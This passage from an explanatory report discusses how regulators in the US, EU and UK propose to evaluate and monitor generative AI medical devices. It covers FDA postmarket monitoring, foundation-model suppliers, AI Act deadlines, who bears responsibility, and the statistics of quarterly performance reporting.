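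- **Clinical confirmation** checks whether the device works in realistic conditions. Developers might run it on old patient data, run it in a hospital without showing staff its output, use actors as patients, have clinicians judge its answers or carry out a prospective study.

The FDA would evaluate the finished product that users see, not just the language model underneath it (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). That is a sound choice because the tool's instructions, database and screens also affect its answers. Lenz sees little in the approach beyond ordinary verification and validation under new names. She adds that the paper leaves out the earlier question of how a developer should specify what such a device must do.

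A high score on a reusable benchmark may partly reflect the model's prior exposure to the test, as with the medical exam questions described earlier. Clinical confirmation is a better safeguard against this, especially if it uses recent patients whose records cannot have been in the model's training data.

### Monitoring a model that belongs to another company

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists three ways the FDA suggests monitoring a generative AI device after sale. The manufacturer could repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, or track drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI programs could do some of this work. They would be cheaper than clinicians but might make the same mistakes as the device.

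Repeating the benchmarks, like rerunning fixed test cases, could catch a harmful change in the underlying language model but not a harmful change in the hospital's patients or treatments. The clinicians' review could catch both kinds of change if the sample was large enough and the reviewers could find out what happened to the patients.

Many devices will use a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained by another company. The device's maker would remain responsible for the finished product even though it doesn't control that model. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to the supplier's updates, and suggests contracts and technical controls. For example, a contract might require 60 days' notice of any change, and the tool could block any version its maker hasn't tested.

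The FDA also proposes voluntary "master files", in which suppliers would give it confidential information about their models. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to a file in its application without seeing the supplier's trade secrets. As Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out, a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. Because the files are voluntary, a supplier that earns little from medicine may not submit one.

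### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports the idea because it would save companies time and money and still give the FDA more evidence. Lenz doubts it will happen. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed companies to settle some remaining questions with data collected after sale, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make that trade.

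If a company tests a device on 400 patients with a disease and it detects the disease in 360 of them, or 90%, the device's true sensitivity is probably between 87% and 93%. If the FDA accepted a test on 100 such patients with the same detection rate, the range would widen to between about 84% and 96%, and monitoring would have to supply the other 300 cases. That would take 300 days at one hospital with one case a day, or three days across 100 such hospitals.

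The trade looks good only if those hospitals confirm the diagnoses of all their patients, including those the device cleared. A fair version of the rule would therefore require a working source of outcome data before the device is sold, and would limit how many patients it could affect until the results came in.

The FDA is already trying something like this on a small scale. According to MedTech Dive, the agency's TEMPO pilot exempts participating companies from some pre-sale authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

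### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life. Most decision support software that counts as a device falls into class IIa or higher, because it provides information for diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers must update a periodic safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices, and at least every year for classes IIb and III.

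These reports must include sales figures, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. MAUDE lacks this information, and in the EU the public generally cannot see it either. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, but this does little to detect silent degradation because incidents that nobody recognises are not recorded.

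The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Developers will have to monitor performance throughout a system's life. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, keep logs, monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Hospitals that control the input data will also have to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This roughly matches responsibility for a broken laboratory feed to the ability to repair it.

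A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to two different dates:

- **December 2, 2027** applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients.
- **August 2, 2028** applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Software in class IIa or higher needs one.

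Most clinical decision support devices therefore have until August 2028 to comply. Emergency triage software that is also a medical device appears to fall into both groups, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Systems already on sale by their deadline generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities' systems have a separate deadline. The rules for devices may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of its high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

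In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect on June 16, 2025. Manufacturers must have a monitoring plan, look for trends in incidents and write periodic reports. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner for deaths or serious threats to public health. Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties for hospitals. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

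### The dispute over who is responsible

The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

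The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model suppliers and health systems, is more concerned about the burden of regulation. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports the two-axis framework but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that small differences in how the FDA classifies devices could lead to big differences in requirements, which would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries. It also prefers tests of specific clinical tasks to broad claims of "competency", and asks the FDA to develop the tests with industry.

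These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Chamber is mostly arguing about how much evidence the rules should require, and the providers are mostly arguing about who should supply it. A rule could require little monitoring of a low-risk tool and still make its developer do all of it.

The providers' argument is persuasive for faults that a developer builds into a model or introduces in an update. Most hospitals can't examine the training data, and it would be wasteful for 100 of them to repeat the same test. The argument is weaker for faults that start inside a hospital. A developer can't know that a laboratory has renamed a test unless the hospital tells it or gives it access to the data feed. Owens takes a similar view in MedTech Dive. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and hospitals should vet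 the tools and use them responsibly.

Device makers could use much the same argument against their own suppliers. A company that builds a tool on someone else's language model can't inspect the training data either, but under the FDA's paper, it would still be responsible for the result. Each party can meet its responsibilities only if it can get the information it needs from its supplier, and contracts are probably the quickest way to arrange that. A hospital's contract could guarantee notice of updates, access to the scores and the right to switch back to an earlier version.

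### ECRI's plan to track devices in hospitals

Neither side's position solves the problem of small hospitals, which need to combine their data. Schabacker announced at a conference on November 18, 2026, that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management reports that he was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable, budget or names. The following month, ECRI set out the 12-month plan described earlier.

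An outside organisation can compare hospitals, which no single hospital can do, and unlike a manufacturer it has no product to defend. If a model's accuracy fell at three hospitals that had all bought the same scanner, ECRI might find the link. But the hospitals that volunteer probably already have good data and staff to analyse them, so the results may look better than they would elsewhere. Because the project covers AI devices, it also leaves out many of the risk scores that hospitals build themselves.

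### Would quarterly reports work?

Babic and colleagues propose a more general solution: manufacturers would send the FDA updates every three months. These would describe any significant change to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They would also report the device's performance, including how it varies between groups of patients and whether similar patients get similar results. The researchers chose three months because the FDA already updates MAUDE that often. They want the FDA to recommend performance measures, with advice from industry.

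Quarterly reporting would fix an important fault in the present system, which depends on somebody connecting one patient's injury with a model. The EU's periodic reports, though less frequent, suggest that regular reporting is practical. With about 1,500 AI devices authorised, the FDA would have up to 6,000 quarterly reports to read each year.

The data are a bigger obstacle. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of patients can change without the manufacturer knowing. A hospital with one confirmed case a day would collect about 91 in a quarter. By the earlier calculation, that is just enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, but detecting a fall to 85% would take 316 cases. For breast screening, the report would describe the software's accuracy two years earlier.

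Confirming every outcome for one model at this hospital would also take up most of a clinician's working time, at the earlier estimate of five minutes per record. Checking only a quarter of the patients without an alert would cut the work by about two thirds, but it would make a fall in sensitivity hard to tell from chance. The clinician would expect to find two missed cases if sensitivity was still 90% and four or five if it had fallen to 80%.

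A cheaper scheme would collect different information at different intervals. Every quarter, manufacturers could report software versions, the number of patients, alert rates and missing inputs, which can often be collected automatically. Once a year, they could pay a sample of hospitals to confirm diagnoses and report the accuracy at each one. Where the record already contains a reliable outcome, quarterly accuracy reports would cost little more. The annual sample would miss faults at hospitals outside it, so every hospital would still have to check its own data feeds.
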